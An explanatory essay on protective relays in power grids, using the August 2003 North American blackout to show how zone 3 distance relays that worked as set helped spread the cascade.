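# Relay settings as misspecified objectives: how protection that works as set can spread a blackout

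## What a protective relay is asked to do

A protective relay is a device that measures electric current and voltage at one place in a power grid and orders a circuit breaker to open when the measurements meet a set condition. The breaker then disconnects a line, a generator, a transformer or a block of customers. This automatic disconnection is called a trip. Engineers choose the condition in advance, and the numbers and logic that define it are the relay's setting. Large grids depend on many relays to disconnect damaged equipment before the damage spreads. In several large blackouts, including that of August 14, 2003, in the United States and Canada, relays that worked as set also disconnected undamaged equipment, which left the rest of the grid worse off.

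### How power moves through a grid

Electricity divides among all the paths between generators and customers in inverse proportion to each path's impedance, which is its opposition to alternating current, measured in ohms, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Operators can't steer the flow, except with devices too expensive for general use. Suppose two parallel lines carry 900 megawatts between two cities, and one has an impedance of 10 ohms and the other 20. The first carries 600 megawatts and the second 300. If the first line is disconnected while supply and demand stay the same, all 900 megawatts move to the second almost at once, tripling its load. Heavier flow heats a conductor, which makes it stretch and sag towards whatever lies below it. Operators therefore keep each line under a thermal limit, and they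 try to run the grid so that it would survive the sudden loss of any one line or generator.

Frequency shows whether generation matches demand. Grids store very little electricity, so generators must produce it at the moment of use. The frequency rises above its nominal value (60 cycles per second in North America) when they produce too much and falls below it when they produce too little.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which needs a longer explanation. Active power, in megawatts, is the power that does work: it heats, lights and turns motors. Reactive power, in megavars, is a flow that swings back and forth between generators and the magnetic and electric fields of equipment, and delivers no net energy. Motors, transformers and heavily loaded lines absorb it; capacitors supply it, and generators can do either. The voltage drop along a line is roughly

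ΔV ≈ (R·P + X·Q) / V

where P and Q are the active and reactive power that the line delivers, R is its resistance and X its reactance, the part of impedance that comes from magnetic fields. On a high-voltage line X is often ten times R or more, so Q dominates. Take a 345-kilovolt line with 3 ohms of resistance and 30 of reactance. Delivering 300 megawatts costs about 2.6 kilovolts, whereas delivering 300 megavars costs about 26. A device that absorbs reactive power draws it through such lines and so pulls down the voltage where it stands. Operators use the same effect on purpose: when voltage is too high, they have generators absorb reactive power to lower it.

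### Faults, breakers and the four kinds of relay

A fault is a short circuit, for instance between two conductors of a line or between a conductor and the ground. Lightning causes many faults, and failed insulation and sagging conductors cause others. The resulting current can be many times the normal load.

Faults must be cleared quickly because the current can destroy equipment and because a fault upsets the generators around it. While the fault lasts, the voltage nearby collapses and those generators can deliver little electrical power, but their turbines keep driving them, so they speed up. If this goes on too long, they fall out of step with the rest of the grid. GE Vernova's *The Philosophy of Protective Relaying*, a textbook chapter from the 1950s, shows in a plot for one system that the faster the relay and breaker clear a fault, the more power the line can carry beforehand without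 a loss of synchronism. Installing faster relays was therefore a cheaper way to carry more power than building new lines.

At a substation, instrument transformers scale the line's current and voltage down to levels that the relay can measure. The relay compares these measurements with its setting. If they meet the condition, it closes a circuit from the station battery to the breaker's trip coil, and the breaker opens. At two utilities in the American Midwest, Xcel Energy and Great River Energy, breakers on 345-kilovolt lines interrupt the current within two cycles, about 33 milliseconds, and most others do so within three (Mulawarman, Arndt and colleagues, *Case Study*, 2025).

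Protection is cruder than control. According to *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, control systems mostly adjust quantities such as voltage and loading to keep them within limits, while protection disconnects equipment to isolate a fault or prevent damage. A line relay can only trip the line or leave it in service, so it can't reduce the current slightly.

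An overcurrent relay trips when current exceeds a threshold, and often trips sooner when the excess is larger. A voltage relay trips when voltage stays above or below a limit for a set time, since low voltage can damage motors and high voltage can break down insulation. Some frequency relays disconnect a generator before abnormal speed damages its turbine blades. Others disconnect blocks of customers when frequency falls very low, which is called load shedding and is meant to save the rest of the system from collapse.

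The fourth kind, the distance relay, divides voltage by current and trips when the result is low enough to suggest a fault within its reach. If a line has an impedance of 0.3 ohms per kilometre and a solid short circuit occurs 50 kilometres away, the ratio at the relay is 15 ohms whether the current is large or small, so it gives the distance to the fault. An overcurrent relay's reach varies, because fault current depends on the number and strength of the generators feeding it. In ordinary service, the ratio of voltage to current is much higher than during a fault. A 345-kilovolt line has about 199 kilovolts between each conductor and ground, so at 1,000 amperes the relay computes about 199 ohms.

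### Three zones, and why backup reaches past its own line

A distance relay usually has several elements, each with its own reach and delay. Zone 1 trips without deliberate delay and covers most of the relay's own line. *Grouped Protection Elements*, a chapter of a General Electric relay manual, gives its typical reach as 80 to 90 per cent of the line. The remainder is a margin for errors in the instrument transformers, the relay and the estimate of the line's impedance. Without that margin, the relay could trip a healthy line for a fault just beyond the far station. Zone 2 covers the rest of the line and some way beyond, typically reaching 125 per cent of the line's impedance. It trips after a delay that *Application of Settings*, from another such manual, gives as 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

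Zone 3 has the longest reach and the longest time delay. It provides backup for faults on other lines, because the protection of those lines can fail. According to the GE Vernova textbook, the relay may lose its current or voltage measurements, the battery may fail, or there may be a fault in the relay itself, the tripping circuit or the breaker. A second relay in the same building shares some of these weaknesses, especially the battery. The textbook therefore recommends placing backup at a different station where possible. From there, the backup relay must reach across its own line and the next one, and it must wait so that the nearer relay can act first. If the nearer breaker clears the fault in time, the backup element resets without tripping. Otherwise it trips, and more of the grid loses power than the fault itself required.

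An event at the West Wing substation in Arizona in June 2004 shows what can happen when local protection fails and backup is slow. NERC's *Transmission System Phase Backup Protection* (2011) reports that a single auxiliary relay failed during a fault on a 230-kilovolt line, and remote relays took 20 to 40 seconds to clear the fault. The system lost ten 500-kilovolt lines, six 230-kilovolt lines and more than 4,500 megawatts of generation, and several of the transformers involved failed catastrophically a couple of weeks later. The utility's investigation concluded that planned backup on those transformers would have cleared the fault much sooner.

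How far a backup element must reach depends on more than the length of the lines. NERC works through a layout in which a relay at station A backs up a line from station B to station D, while a second source feeds B from station C. For a fault at D, both sources send current down the last line. If they are equally strong, that line carries twice the current that the relay measures, and the apparent impedance is

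Z = L1 + 2·L3

where L1 is the impedance of the relay's own line and L3 that of the line beyond. The second source makes the fault look further away than it is. With a margin of 25 per cent, the required reach comes to 112.5 ohms. In a simpler layout, with shorter lines and no second source, it was 25.

### Dependability and security

Protection engineers divide reliability into dependability and security. Dependability is the degree of certainty that a relay will operate correctly when a fault occurs in its zone. Security is the degree of certainty that it will not operate incorrectly, for example during a fault elsewhere or when there is no fault. NERC adopts these definitions from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

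A longer reach finds faults that a shorter one would miss, but it also brings the trip region closer to healthy operation. Suppose the two reaches above were relay settings on a 345-kilovolt line at normal voltage. With a reach of 25 ohms, the ratio of voltage to current falls inside the zone only when current exceeds about 8,000 amperes. With a reach of 112.5 ohms, about 1,770 amperes is enough, and a line of that class may well carry this much as ordinary load on a busy day. If voltage sags by a tenth, the figure drops to about 1,590. Real relays also use the angle between voltage and current, which helps to tell load from faults, so their actual limits are higher, but a longer reach still lowers them. A NERC task force concluded in 2005 that the primary disadvantage of remote backup was this restriction on how much load a circuit can carry in an emergency.

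Adding hardware can also shift the balance. Mulawarman and colleagues describe how Xcel requires two receivers to agree before the breaker opens for some remote trip signals sent over the power line itself. If each receiver independently produces a false signal with probability p and misses a true one with probability q, requiring both cuts the chance of a false trip from p to p² but raises the chance of a missed trip from q to nearly 2q. Pond, Lu and Mack (2009), in *Dependability Versus Security*, call the search for a balance an "age-old battle". Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, a relay manufacturer, says in a white paper (SEL, 2007) that dependability and security cannot both be maximized.

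Engineers must judge whether to prefer the risk of an unnecessary trip or of a failure to trip, and that judgement has changed over time. The 1950s textbook on the GE Vernova site advises that, when they must choose, they should generally prefer the risk of an unnecessary trip, because failure to trip, or excessive delay, had been by far the worse problem in major shutdowns. It bases this on experience and gives no count of cases. West Wing fits the advice. But overreaching and backup distance relays also played a part in the 2003 cascade and in other blackouts before and since. In 2011 NERC suggested that remote backup installed as a safety net might properly favour security over dependability.

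Competent utilities still weigh the same risks and set their relays differently. Xcel applies remote backup even on lines that have local backup and a communication channel for tripping the far end. Great River mostly uses it only where that channel is missing. Its engineers accept the risk of a rare loss of a whole station battery to keep settings simpler because, they told Mulawarman and colleagues, human error in settings causes wrong trips far more often.

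### Why relays act on local measurements

A relay opens a line without first checking conditions across the rest of the grid, partly because there isn't time. A command sent through a utility's ordinary control network may arrive far too late. Great River offers such a command as a low-cost backup for some customer substations, and it can take up to 15 seconds, while a breaker needs only two or three cycles to operate. A human operator is no faster. The GE Vernova textbook says that an alert operator may handle troubles that develop slowly, but that it is unwise to rely on one where important equipment needs quick and accurate action.

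Dedicated channels are much quicker, and many transmission relays use them, chiefly to exchange trip signals between the two ends of a line. They cost money, though, and noise on a channel can imitate a trip signal, a broken channel can block a real one, and an attacker may gain access. PNNL (2020), a report from a US national laboratory, covers ways to make distance relays less vulnerable to attacks through their communication links. Remote backup generally doesn't depend on a link, which is one reason engineers have kept it for cases in which everything else has failed.

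The GE Vernova textbook defines the purpose of protection as promptly removing any element that suffers a short circuit, or that runs so abnormally that it might cause damage or interfere with the effective operation of the rest of the system. It adds that protection should be judged by its contribution to the service that customers receive. A distance relay acts independently, using only the current and voltage of one element. But whether a trip will help the rest of the system or its customers depends on where the power flows next and how much the other lines are already carrying, which the relay does not measure.

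Engineers bridge that gap beforehand by studying what they consider a credible range of operating conditions and choosing a setting that gives good results across it. The setting stays in force even when the grid leaves that range. Defective or wrongly set relays have contributed substantially to some blackouts. The harder case is a relay that works properly, has the setting its engineers intended, and opens its breaker under exactly the condition they specified, yet defeats its purpose by helping to bring down the grid.

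## How a heavily loaded line came to look like a short circuit in 2003

At 16:05:57 on August 14, 2003, a zone 3 relay tripped the 345-kilovolt line from the Sammis power station to the Star substation in Ohio, although there was no fault on the line or beyond it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the relay "operated as it was designed to do". The line was the last 345-kilovolt path from southeastern Ohio into the north of the state. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units had shut down and the blackout had reached eight US states and Ontario, in an area with an estimated 50 million people.

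### The hour before the trip

FirstEnergy, the utility that operated the line, had lost three other 345-kilovolt lines since 15:05. Each had touched trees that the company had allowed to grow too close, so its relays detected a real short circuit. None was carrying more than its emergency rating. NERC's technical analysis of July 2004, reproduced in EZ-pdh's engineering course *EE420 Systems Failure Anatomy of a Blackout*, puts the loading of the second line, Hanna-Juniper, at 87.5 per cent of its rating and that of the third, Star-South Canton, at 93.2 per cent of its emergency rating.

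The power these lines had carried shifted to the remaining lines, including a network of 138-kilovolt lines around Akron. Seven of those tripped between 15:39 and 15:59, and then a slow circuit breaker at one substation caused the loss of five more at once. FirstEnergy's operators didn't follow this as it happened because their alarm software had stopped working at 14:14. At 15:56 PJM, the coordinator for a neighbouring part of the grid, called to say it thought Sammis-Star was over its emergency limit. FirstEnergy could not confirm this, and its operators still believed the trouble was outside their system.

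Sammis-Star had been overloaded since 15:42. At 16:05:55 another heavily loaded line, the 138-kilovolt Dale-West Canton, tripped and shifted more power onto Sammis-Star, which tripped two seconds later. Just before it tripped, fault recorders measured 2,850 amperes on the line, 130 per cent of its emergency rating of 2,193 amperes.

That percentage depends on whose rating one uses. At 345 kilovolts, 2,193 amperes corresponds to 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit that combines active and reactive power. FirstEnergy used this figure as both the normal and the emergency limit. PJM, the neighbouring utility AEP, and FirstEnergy's coordinator, MISO, were using an emergency limit of 1,076 MVA, which put the line at about 158 per cent. The investigators could not establish when or why FirstEnergy had changed its rating. The limit applied to substation equipment rather than to the conductor, so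 sagging was not an issue on this line, according to the analysis in EZ-pdh.

### From voltage and current to a trip

The investigators found neither a fault nor a major power swing when the line tripped. Current was very high and voltage was low. From its modelling, the task force estimated that voltage at Star was 90.8 per cent of nominal shortly before the trip. Reactive power flow on the line was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day. All three conditions brought the relay closer to tripping.

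Let V be the voltage between two conductors of a three-phase line, so that the voltage from each conductor to ground is V/√3. The total power flow, active and reactive together, is S = √3·V·I. The apparent impedance, the ratio that the relay computes, is therefore

|Z| = (V/√3) / I = V² / S

The apparent impedance is in ohms when V is in kilovolts and S is in MVA. It falls as the load rises. It also falls with the square of the voltage if the flow in MVA stays the same, so a 10 per cent voltage drop reduces it by 19 per cent.

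The impedance has a size and an angle, φ, by which the current lags the voltage. The tangent of φ is the ratio of reactive to active power. The angle is small when a line delivers mostly active power, but it may be about 85 degrees during a short circuit on a high-voltage line, because the line's impedance is nearly all reactance.

Many distance relays have a trip zone in the shape of a circle. On a graph with resistance along the horizontal axis and reactance along the vertical one, the circle passes through the origin, which represents the relay's own position. Its diameter, Zr, is the relay's greatest reach, and it points at an angle θ that engineers match roughly to the angle of a fault. Any triangle drawn on the diameter of a circle, with its third corner on the edge, has a right angle at that corner. The reach in some other direction φ is therefore

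Zr·cos(θ − φ)

and the relay trips, once its delay has run out, if

V² / S < Zr·cos(θ − φ)

For example, suppose the relay on a 345-kilovolt line has a reach of 120 ohms at 85 degrees. These are not the settings at Sammis. At a load angle of 30 degrees, the reach is 120 × cos 55°, or about 69 ohms. At full voltage, the relay therefore trips at a flow of 345² / 69, or about 1,730 MVA. The table repeats the calculation for a lower voltage, for a larger share of reactive power, and for both together.

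| Voltage | Load angle | Reach at that angle | Trips above | Current at that point | Active power at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30° | 69 ohms | 1,730 MVA | 2,890 A | 1,500 MW |
| 90% | 30° | 69 ohms | 1,400 MVA | 2,600 A | 1,210 MW |
| 100% | 45° | 92 ohms | 1,295 MVA | 2,170 A | 915 MW |
| 90% | 45° | 92 ohms | 1,050 MVA | 1,950 A | 740 MW |

At 90 per cent voltage and 45 degrees, the limit is about 1,050 MVA. The active power the line can deliver before it trips has halved, although the setting is the same in every row. An engineer who checked this relay only at a normal day's voltage and load angle would find a comfortable margin, but most of it would disappear under the conditions that follow the loss of several other lines.

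High current and low voltage also tend to occur together, because when lines go out of service, the remaining ones carry more current and absorb more reactive power, which lowers the voltage further. The task force attributed the tenfold rise on Sammis-Star to the overload, while NERC attributed it to the worsening conditions around Cleveland and Akron. Neither called the result a voltage collapse, in which voltage falls uncontrollably because the supply of reactive power has run out. Voltage around Akron was low, but it settled again after each line tripped.

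At 2,850 amperes, the apparent impedance of Sammis-Star was about 70 ohms if the voltage at the Sammis end was nominal, and about 63 ohms if it was as low as at Star. According to the analysis that EZ-pdh reprints, engineers had set the relay that tripped, at Sammis, to detect a fault on the 138-kilovolt side of a transformer at Star in case a breaker there failed to open. The relay therefore had to reach through the whole line and the transformer, whose impedance makes such a fault look further away. As the loading rose, the apparent impedance gradually shrank until it entered the circle. Engineers call this load encroachment.

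The investigators compared the overload to a remote three-phase fault, which joins all three conductors and leaves their currents equal, as ordinary load does. A short circuit between one conductor and the ground unbalances the currents, and other relays can detect the imbalance. The angle between voltage and current still differs between a three-phase fault and load, but a circular zone covers a wide range of angles. Some of that range is useful because a real fault may pass through an arc, whose resistance brings the angle closer to that of load.

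### Why the delay did not help

The task force gives the usual delay of a zone 3 relay as one to two seconds, which is enough time for a nearer relay to clear a fault. But the overload on Sammis-Star came from customers who were still using power, and no nearer relay was designed to reduce that load. Once the measurement entered the circle, it stayed there until the timer ran out. The recorded times are consistent with this, since Dale-West Canton tripped two seconds before Sammis-Star, about the length of a zone 3 delay. The loss of Dale-West Canton probably moved the measurement into the circle, after the earlier 138-kilovolt trips had brought it close.

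If the relay had waited ten seconds, the line would still have opened, only about eight seconds later, unless someone had disconnected customers in the meantime. Operators would have needed minutes to act, and a backup relay that waits that long is of little use against a real fault; at West Wing the following year, even 20 to 40 seconds was too long.

The line also stayed out once it had tripped. Most faults on overhead lines are temporary, so breakers often close again automatically after a moment to restore the line. By design, they don't do this after a backup trip.

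### Thirteen more lines in under five minutes

Between 16:06:01 and 16:10:38.6, another thirteen important lines, at 345 and 138 kilovolts, tripped on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays in Michigan that engineers had set to do the same job. According to the task force, the zone 2 relays reached more than 200 per cent beyond what they needed for their own line, and they had no intentional delay to allow for the failure of a remote breaker. The task force found that all of these relays had operated according to their settings.

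For the first three minutes after Sammis-Star tripped, the grid adjusted to the loss. Michigan had been importing about 150 megawatts over the lines in question; afterwards it exported about 200 megawatts to FirstEnergy, and the flow held steady. At 16:08:59 a 345-kilovolt line through central Ohio, Galion-Ohio Central-Muskingum, tripped several times in quick succession. A zone 3 relay caused one of those trips, but ground faults caused the first and last.

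Seven seconds later the East Lima-Fostoria Central line tripped on zone 3, when its current was high and its voltage was down to 80 per cent of normal. This cut the main path for power from the south and west into Cleveland and Toledo. The flow from Michigan into northern Ohio rose from 200 to 2,300 megawatts, and power from as far away as Pennsylvania and New Jersey began to reach the same customers through New York and Ontario.

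At 16:10:36 the Argenta-Battle Creek, Argenta-Tompkins and Battle Creek-Oneida lines in south-central Michigan tripped within about 0.6 seconds. Two more Michigan lines followed. At 16:10:38.6 a zone 3 relay opened the last 345-kilovolt connection from northern Ohio to Pennsylvania, leaving Detroit, Toledo and Cleveland to draw power through Ontario. That flow had been 250 to 350 megawatts and peaked at 3,700 megawatts less than a second later.

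In the task force's simulation, the two Ohio lines had exceeded their ratings before they tripped, but the groups of lines into eastern Michigan from the west and north had not. The simulation therefore doesn't fully support the task force's summary, which says that the zone 2 and zone 3 relays tripped after each line overloaded. Low voltage, more reactive power or a swing in the flow could have brought a Michigan line's apparent impedance into the circle while its current was still within the thermal limit. In the worked example, at 90 per cent voltage and 45 degrees, the relay trips at 1,950 amperes, below the 2,193 that FirstEnergy allowed on Sammis-Star.

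From 16:10:38 onwards, generators in different regions began to fall out of step, and the flows between them surged back and forth. Fast zone 1 relays now tripped as well, including those on two lines between Pennsylvania and New York, 177 and 207 miles long. The zone 1 circle grows with the length of the line, so a large swing was very likely to enter it, and zone 1 has no timer to delay the trip. According to EZ-pdh, those two lines had no zone 3 relays.

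### What might have happened without the zone 2 and zone 3 trips

The task force judged that if the lines had not tripped so quickly, each might have stayed in service for as long as 20 to 30 minutes while its conductors heated up, before it sagged into something and suffered a real ground fault. Its example was Dale-West Canton, which carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it tripped. NERC likewise concluded that heating was not a problem over such short times and that relays should not have tripped these lines for overload.

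The task force acknowledged that its estimate was rough. The time to a fault depends on wind, loading, line length, and the line's tension and ground clearance along every span, and even sophisticated modelling could not predict it. The task force allowed for anything from 15 minutes to an hour. It thought the grid would probably have stayed stable during that time and readjusted after each loss, because generators did not begin to lose synchronism before 16:10:38.

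Judging by other lines that afternoon, some of the delays could have been much shorter. Star-South Canton lasted only ten minutes at about 120 per cent of its normal rating before it tripped for good, and Hanna-Juniper touched a tree without being overloaded. The central Ohio line had real ground faults three minutes after Sammis-Star opened, so disabling its zone 3 relay would probably not have kept it in service. But the Michigan lines within their ratings were unlikely to sag dangerously, and they might have lasted longer than the task force estimated for overloaded lines.

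More time would have helped only if someone, or some automatic device, had used it. FirstEnergy's operators disconnected no customers during the 24 minutes that Sammis-Star was overloaded. They were starting to understand that something was wrong, and had begun sending staff to substations at 15:48, but another 20 minutes might not have been enough. The task force says only that people might have recognized the growing problem and acted.

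The area lacked automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage, which would not have depended on the operators. FirstEnergy had frequency relays that could disconnect customers, but frequency had hardly changed. The loss of Sammis-Star raised it by only 0.02 hertz for a moment. The relays began to act only at 16:10:39, after northern Ohio had lost its 345-kilovolt links to the south and east. The task force's modelling indicates that a low-voltage scheme might have operated by the time East Lima-Fostoria Central tripped, and might have removed enough load to reduce or eliminate the later overloads. NERC saw a high probability that such a scheme could have confined the outage to the Cleveland-Akron area.

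The investigators calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have raised the voltage at Star from 90.8 to 95.9 per cent and cut the current on Sammis-Star from 120 to 101 per cent of its rating. Together these changes would have raised the ratio of voltage to current by about a quarter, moving the relay's measurement away from the trip zone. The task force concluded that this could have averted the blackout. The 1,500 megawatts is about 2.4 per cent of the 61,800 megawatts of load that the blackout eventually affected, though the operators would have had to know that they needed to shed it.

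### Causing the blackout and accelerating its spread

The task force concluded that the zone 2 and zone 3 relays in Ohio and Michigan did not cause the blackout but certainly made it much larger and accelerated its spread. It called them the common mode of failure behind that acceleration. The relays acted too quickly for operators to intervene, and the tools and automatic equipment then available could not stop the cascade either.

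NERC counted something as a cause of the blackout only if it existed beforehand and was necessary for the blackout, and the causes together had to be sufficient. Its list has three groups: FirstEnergy's operators did not know the condition of their own system, the company had not kept trees away from its lines, and the regional coordinators gave inadequate support. NERC listed the effects of zone 3 relays separately, among deficiencies that needed further investigation. It looked for causes only before the Sammis-Star line tripped because the installed protection and controls could hardly have stopped what followed.

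This reasoning is convincing for the thirteen later trips, but less so for Sammis-Star. That trip was also a zone 3 operation on load, and both investigations treat it as the turning point. Engineers had chosen the setting beforehand, just as FirstEnergy had chosen how often to cut its trees. But under NERC's test, the setting was a cause only if the blackout would not have happened without it. Load was still growing and no one was shedding it, so the line might have failed a little later for another reason. The evidence supports only the possibility that a different setting would have prevented the blackout.

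NERC found fault with the settings because many of the zone 3 relays that operated that day lacked an adequate margin above the emergency thermal ratings of their lines. It recommended that a zone 3 relay, if used, should not operate at or below 150 per cent of the line's emergency current rating, at 85 per cent voltage and a 30-degree load angle. Rules on how much load a relay must tolerate followed. Many regions had already stopped using zone 3 on lines of 230 kilovolts and above, while others disputed whether to remove it. NERC, which was founded after the Northeast blackout of 1965, listed that blackout among the events that the August 14 blackout resembled.

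Besides criticizing the margins of individual relays, the task force found that the settings for lines, generators and load shedding across the Northeast were not coordinated to make a cascade less likely or less severe, and that nobody had intended them to be.

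## Three meanings of a correct trip

The task force concluded that the Sammis relay had operated as designed because its behaviour matched its setting. A trip that matches the relay's setting can still be wrong, either because someone entered the setting incorrectly or because the setting the engineers wanted harms the grid. To tell these cases apart, one has to trace the setting back to the reasons for it.

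### From a purpose to a number

Take a backup element like the one at Sammis, with the 120-ohm reach from the earlier example. The grid needs short circuits removed quickly and healthy lines kept in service. The line's owner has the narrower aim of keeping a fault from wrecking a transformer at the far station if a breaker there fails to open.

An engineer turns that aim into a list of cases to study, such as a three-phase fault on the far side of the transformer with other sources feeding it, the line's ordinary load, and its load after a neighbouring line is lost. Each case gives an apparent impedance, and the engineer looks for a reach that includes the faults and excludes the loads.

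The relay cannot directly detect a fault that other protection has failed to clear, so the engineer uses a measurable condition instead. Here the condition is an apparent impedance that stays inside the circle for longer than, say, one second. This works in every case on the engineer's list, but it fails if load keeps the impedance there for that long.

Finally, someone enters the number. The relay receives scaled-down copies of the line's voltage and current, so its reach has to be in scaled-down ohms:

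Z at the relay = Z on the line × (current ratio / voltage ratio)

If the current transformers divide by 400 and the voltage transformers by 3,000, a reach of 120 ohms on the line becomes 16 ohms at the relay. But if the engineer used an outdated drawing and the current transformers really divide by 240, the same 16 ohms corresponds to 200 ohms on the line. The relay will then trip above about 1,040 MVA at full voltage and a load angle of 30 degrees, instead of the 1,730 MVA the engineer calculated.

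### Telling the failures apart

A trip can be correct in three separate senses: the relay followed its setting, the setting matched what the owner's engineers had decided, or that decision served the grid. The table applies these tests to four simplified cases, although a real relay can have several problems at once.

| Case | Did the relay follow its setting? | Did the setting match the engineers' decision? | Did the decision serve the grid? |
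|---|---|---|---|
| Broken relay | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden failure | Not once another event exposes the defect | Yes | Yes |
| Mistyped setting | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sammis-Star | Yes | Yes | No |

A hidden failure is harder to find than the broken auxiliary relay at West Wing, because the defect has no effect until something else goes wrong. Meyur (2022), in *Cascading Failures in Power Grids*, gives the example of a relay that should trip only when current is high and flows in a particular direction. Each condition closes a contact, and the breaker opens when both contacts close. If the direction contact sticks closed, the relay will trip on high current in either direction. Normally the current is too low to trip the relay, but when a fault occurs on another line behind it, the relay disconnects a healthy line just as the grid is losing the faulty one.

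In Meyur's notation, a sound relay trips when its measurement falls in a region R, while a relay with the defect trips anywhere in a larger region H that contains R. The defective relay still trips for every fault it should, so it can trip correctly for years without revealing the defect.

A mistyped setting can stay hidden in the same way. Nobody would notice the 200-ohm reach until the load passed 1,040 MVA, and Meyur counts faulty settings among the main sources of hidden failures. A technician can find the stuck contact by feeding test currents into the relay, but to find the wrong ratio, someone has to compare the number in the relay with the installed equipment. Both checks would probably have found nothing at Sammis, where the investigators reported neither a defect nor an entry error. Someone would have had to check how the relay would behave on a heavily loaded line, at low voltage,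 with several other lines out of service.

The middle answer for Sammis-Star is debatable because it depends on what "decision" means. In the table, it means the behaviour the engineers specified. A broader definition would include their purpose. They chose the reach to catch a fault at the far station, not to trip the line on load, so in that sense the setting did not match their intent. But under that definition every unwanted trip would count as a mistake in the setting, making it impossible to distinguish an entry error from a deliberate choice with a bad consequence.

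A good outcome doesn't prove that a relay worked, either. Meyur simulated the grid around Washington, D.C., choosing at random which relays had hidden failures and running each scenario 20 times. After the loss of selected 500-kilovolt substations, the outages that followed were less extensive when hidden failures were more probable. The balance between load and generation strongly affected how far outages spread, so some of the wrong trips may have improved that balance by luck. Anyone who judged relays only by the size of the blackout would have to call such trips correct. This is one model with few runs, however, and it doesn't show that defective relays are useful.

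### Owners and operators

A generator's owner pays for damage to it, but disconnecting it may affect customers across a whole region. Matthews, Stadie and colleagues (2018), in *Simulating the stochastic dynamics and cascade failure of power networks*, describe the resulting conflict. Equipment owners favour early disconnection to avoid damage, while transmission system operators favour late disconnection to keep as many customers supplied as possible. The paper's example is a debate about relays that disconnect a generator when frequency changes too quickly. Frequency can fall rapidly after the sudden loss of another large generator, when the operator most needs the remaining ones to stay connected.

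Solar plants are a more recent case. pv magazine's *Level 3 alert for solar inverters from nation's power grid reliability council* (2025) reports that many inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, have settings that shut a plant down for up to five minutes after a disturbance. NERC wants plants to stay connected through brief disturbances. The five-minute delay typically exists to protect line workers, so the reason for preferring early disconnection isn't always financial.

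Standards settle part of this dispute by limiting when protection may trip a generator for abnormal voltage or frequency. Texas RE, which oversees reliability on the Texas grid, announced in *Main Articles* (2026) that PRC-024-4 would replace the current version of one such standard on October 1, 2026.

The owner wants an early trip and the operator a late one only when it is uncertain whether the equipment is in danger. If a line has a short circuit, the operator also wants it disconnected within a fraction of a second, and the owner gains nothing by disconnecting a line that is carrying a safe load. The same conflict can arise within one company. FirstEnergy owned the Sammis-Star line and operated the system around it. Its relay was there to limit damage, but its control room needed the line in service.

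Matthews and colleagues also propose measuring a grid's performance in a simulation by the share of total demand that is still connected, averaged over time. If a trip halfway through an hour cuts off a fifth of the demand for the rest of the hour, the score for that hour is 0.9. An engineer could use this to compare settings by their effect on customers. But the score doesn't include damage to equipment, which the owner wanted the protection to prevent. The model is meant for periods of around six hours, whereas the transformers involved at West Wing failed a couple of weeks after the event.

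### How likely a fault must be before a trip is worthwhile

A setting is also a decision under uncertainty, since the same reading can come from a fault or from load. Let p be the probability that there is a fault, given what the relay measures. Let Cf be the cost of a needless trip and Cm the cost of a missed fault, and suppose that the right decision costs nothing extra in either case. Tripping then has an expected cost of (1 − p)·Cf, and staying connected has an expected cost of p·Cm. Tripping is cheaper when

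p > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

If a missed fault does 100 times as much harm as a needless trip, the threshold for tripping is a fault probability of 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The relay should open the line even on a reading that is a false alarm 98 times out of 100.

On an ordinary day, a missed fault could plausibly be this much worse than a needless trip. A grid with its usual margins can survive a needless trip, but a missed fault can destroy transformers. WECC, the reliability body for western North America, treats failures to trip and slow trips as more severe than unnecessary trips.

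The calculation changes once the grid has lost several lines and can no longer survive losing another. If Cf rises to 100, the threshold becomes 50 per cent, but the relay's reach and delay stay the same. The engineer judged the probabilities and costs, explicitly or not, when choosing the reach, and the relay itself calculates neither. Shifting a relay's bias towards security when the grid is under stress is an existing idea.

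The probability of a fault, p, changes too. Suppose that on an ordinary grid, ten of the zone 3 readings that outlast the timer come from faults for every one that comes from load. Then p is 91 per cent. With neighbouring lines out and voltage low, load might produce 50 such readings for the same ten faults, and p falls to 17 per cent. Tripping would still be right by a wide margin if a needless trip did only its ordinary harm. It becomes wrong only because a needless trip now does 100 times as much harm. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the trouble at Sammis was more than a relay confusing load with a fault. Engineers may have been right to accept that confusion on a strong grid, where a needless trip did little harm.

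Stress on the grid doesn't always make it better to keep a line connected, however, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of Cm to Cf, and a lingering fault can also do more harm than usual on a weakened grid. If Cm rose to 1,000 while Cf rose to 100, the threshold would be 9 per cent. Cf also includes only the harm that wouldn't have happened without the trip. If Sammis-Star would have failed within half an hour anyway, and nobody would have used the time to disconnect customers, Cf is the loss of the line for up to half an hour, which is much less than the harm done by the blackout.

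Owners and operators can agree on the probabilities and still disagree about the setting, because they count different costs. Suppose a generator's owner counts some lost sales as 1 and a wrecked turbine as 100. The owner will want a trip when the chance of damage passes 1 per cent. An operator who puts the cost of losing the generator at 25, because customers elsewhere might lose supply, would wait until the chance of damage reached 20 per cent.

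### What counts as a misoperation

NERC's *Standard PRC-004-3* defines a misoperation as the failure of a composite protection system "to operate as intended for protection purposes". The composite system is all the protection that works together for one piece of equipment, except for backup that belongs to other equipment. If one of two relays on a line fails and the other clears the fault properly, there has been no misoperation. The definition has six categories:

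| | During a fault | Without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to trip | The protection does not operate for a fault that it is designed to clear | It does not operate for another condition that it is designed for, such as low voltage |
| Slow trip | It operates so late that protection on other equipment operates too | The same, for a condition other than a fault |
| Unnecessary trip | It operates for a fault on other equipment when it should not | It operates for a condition other than a fault when it should not |

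Trips that on-site staff cause during maintenance or testing do not count. The slow clearing at West Wing began with a failure to trip during a fault, and a relay with Meyur's stuck contact would trip unnecessarily during a fault.

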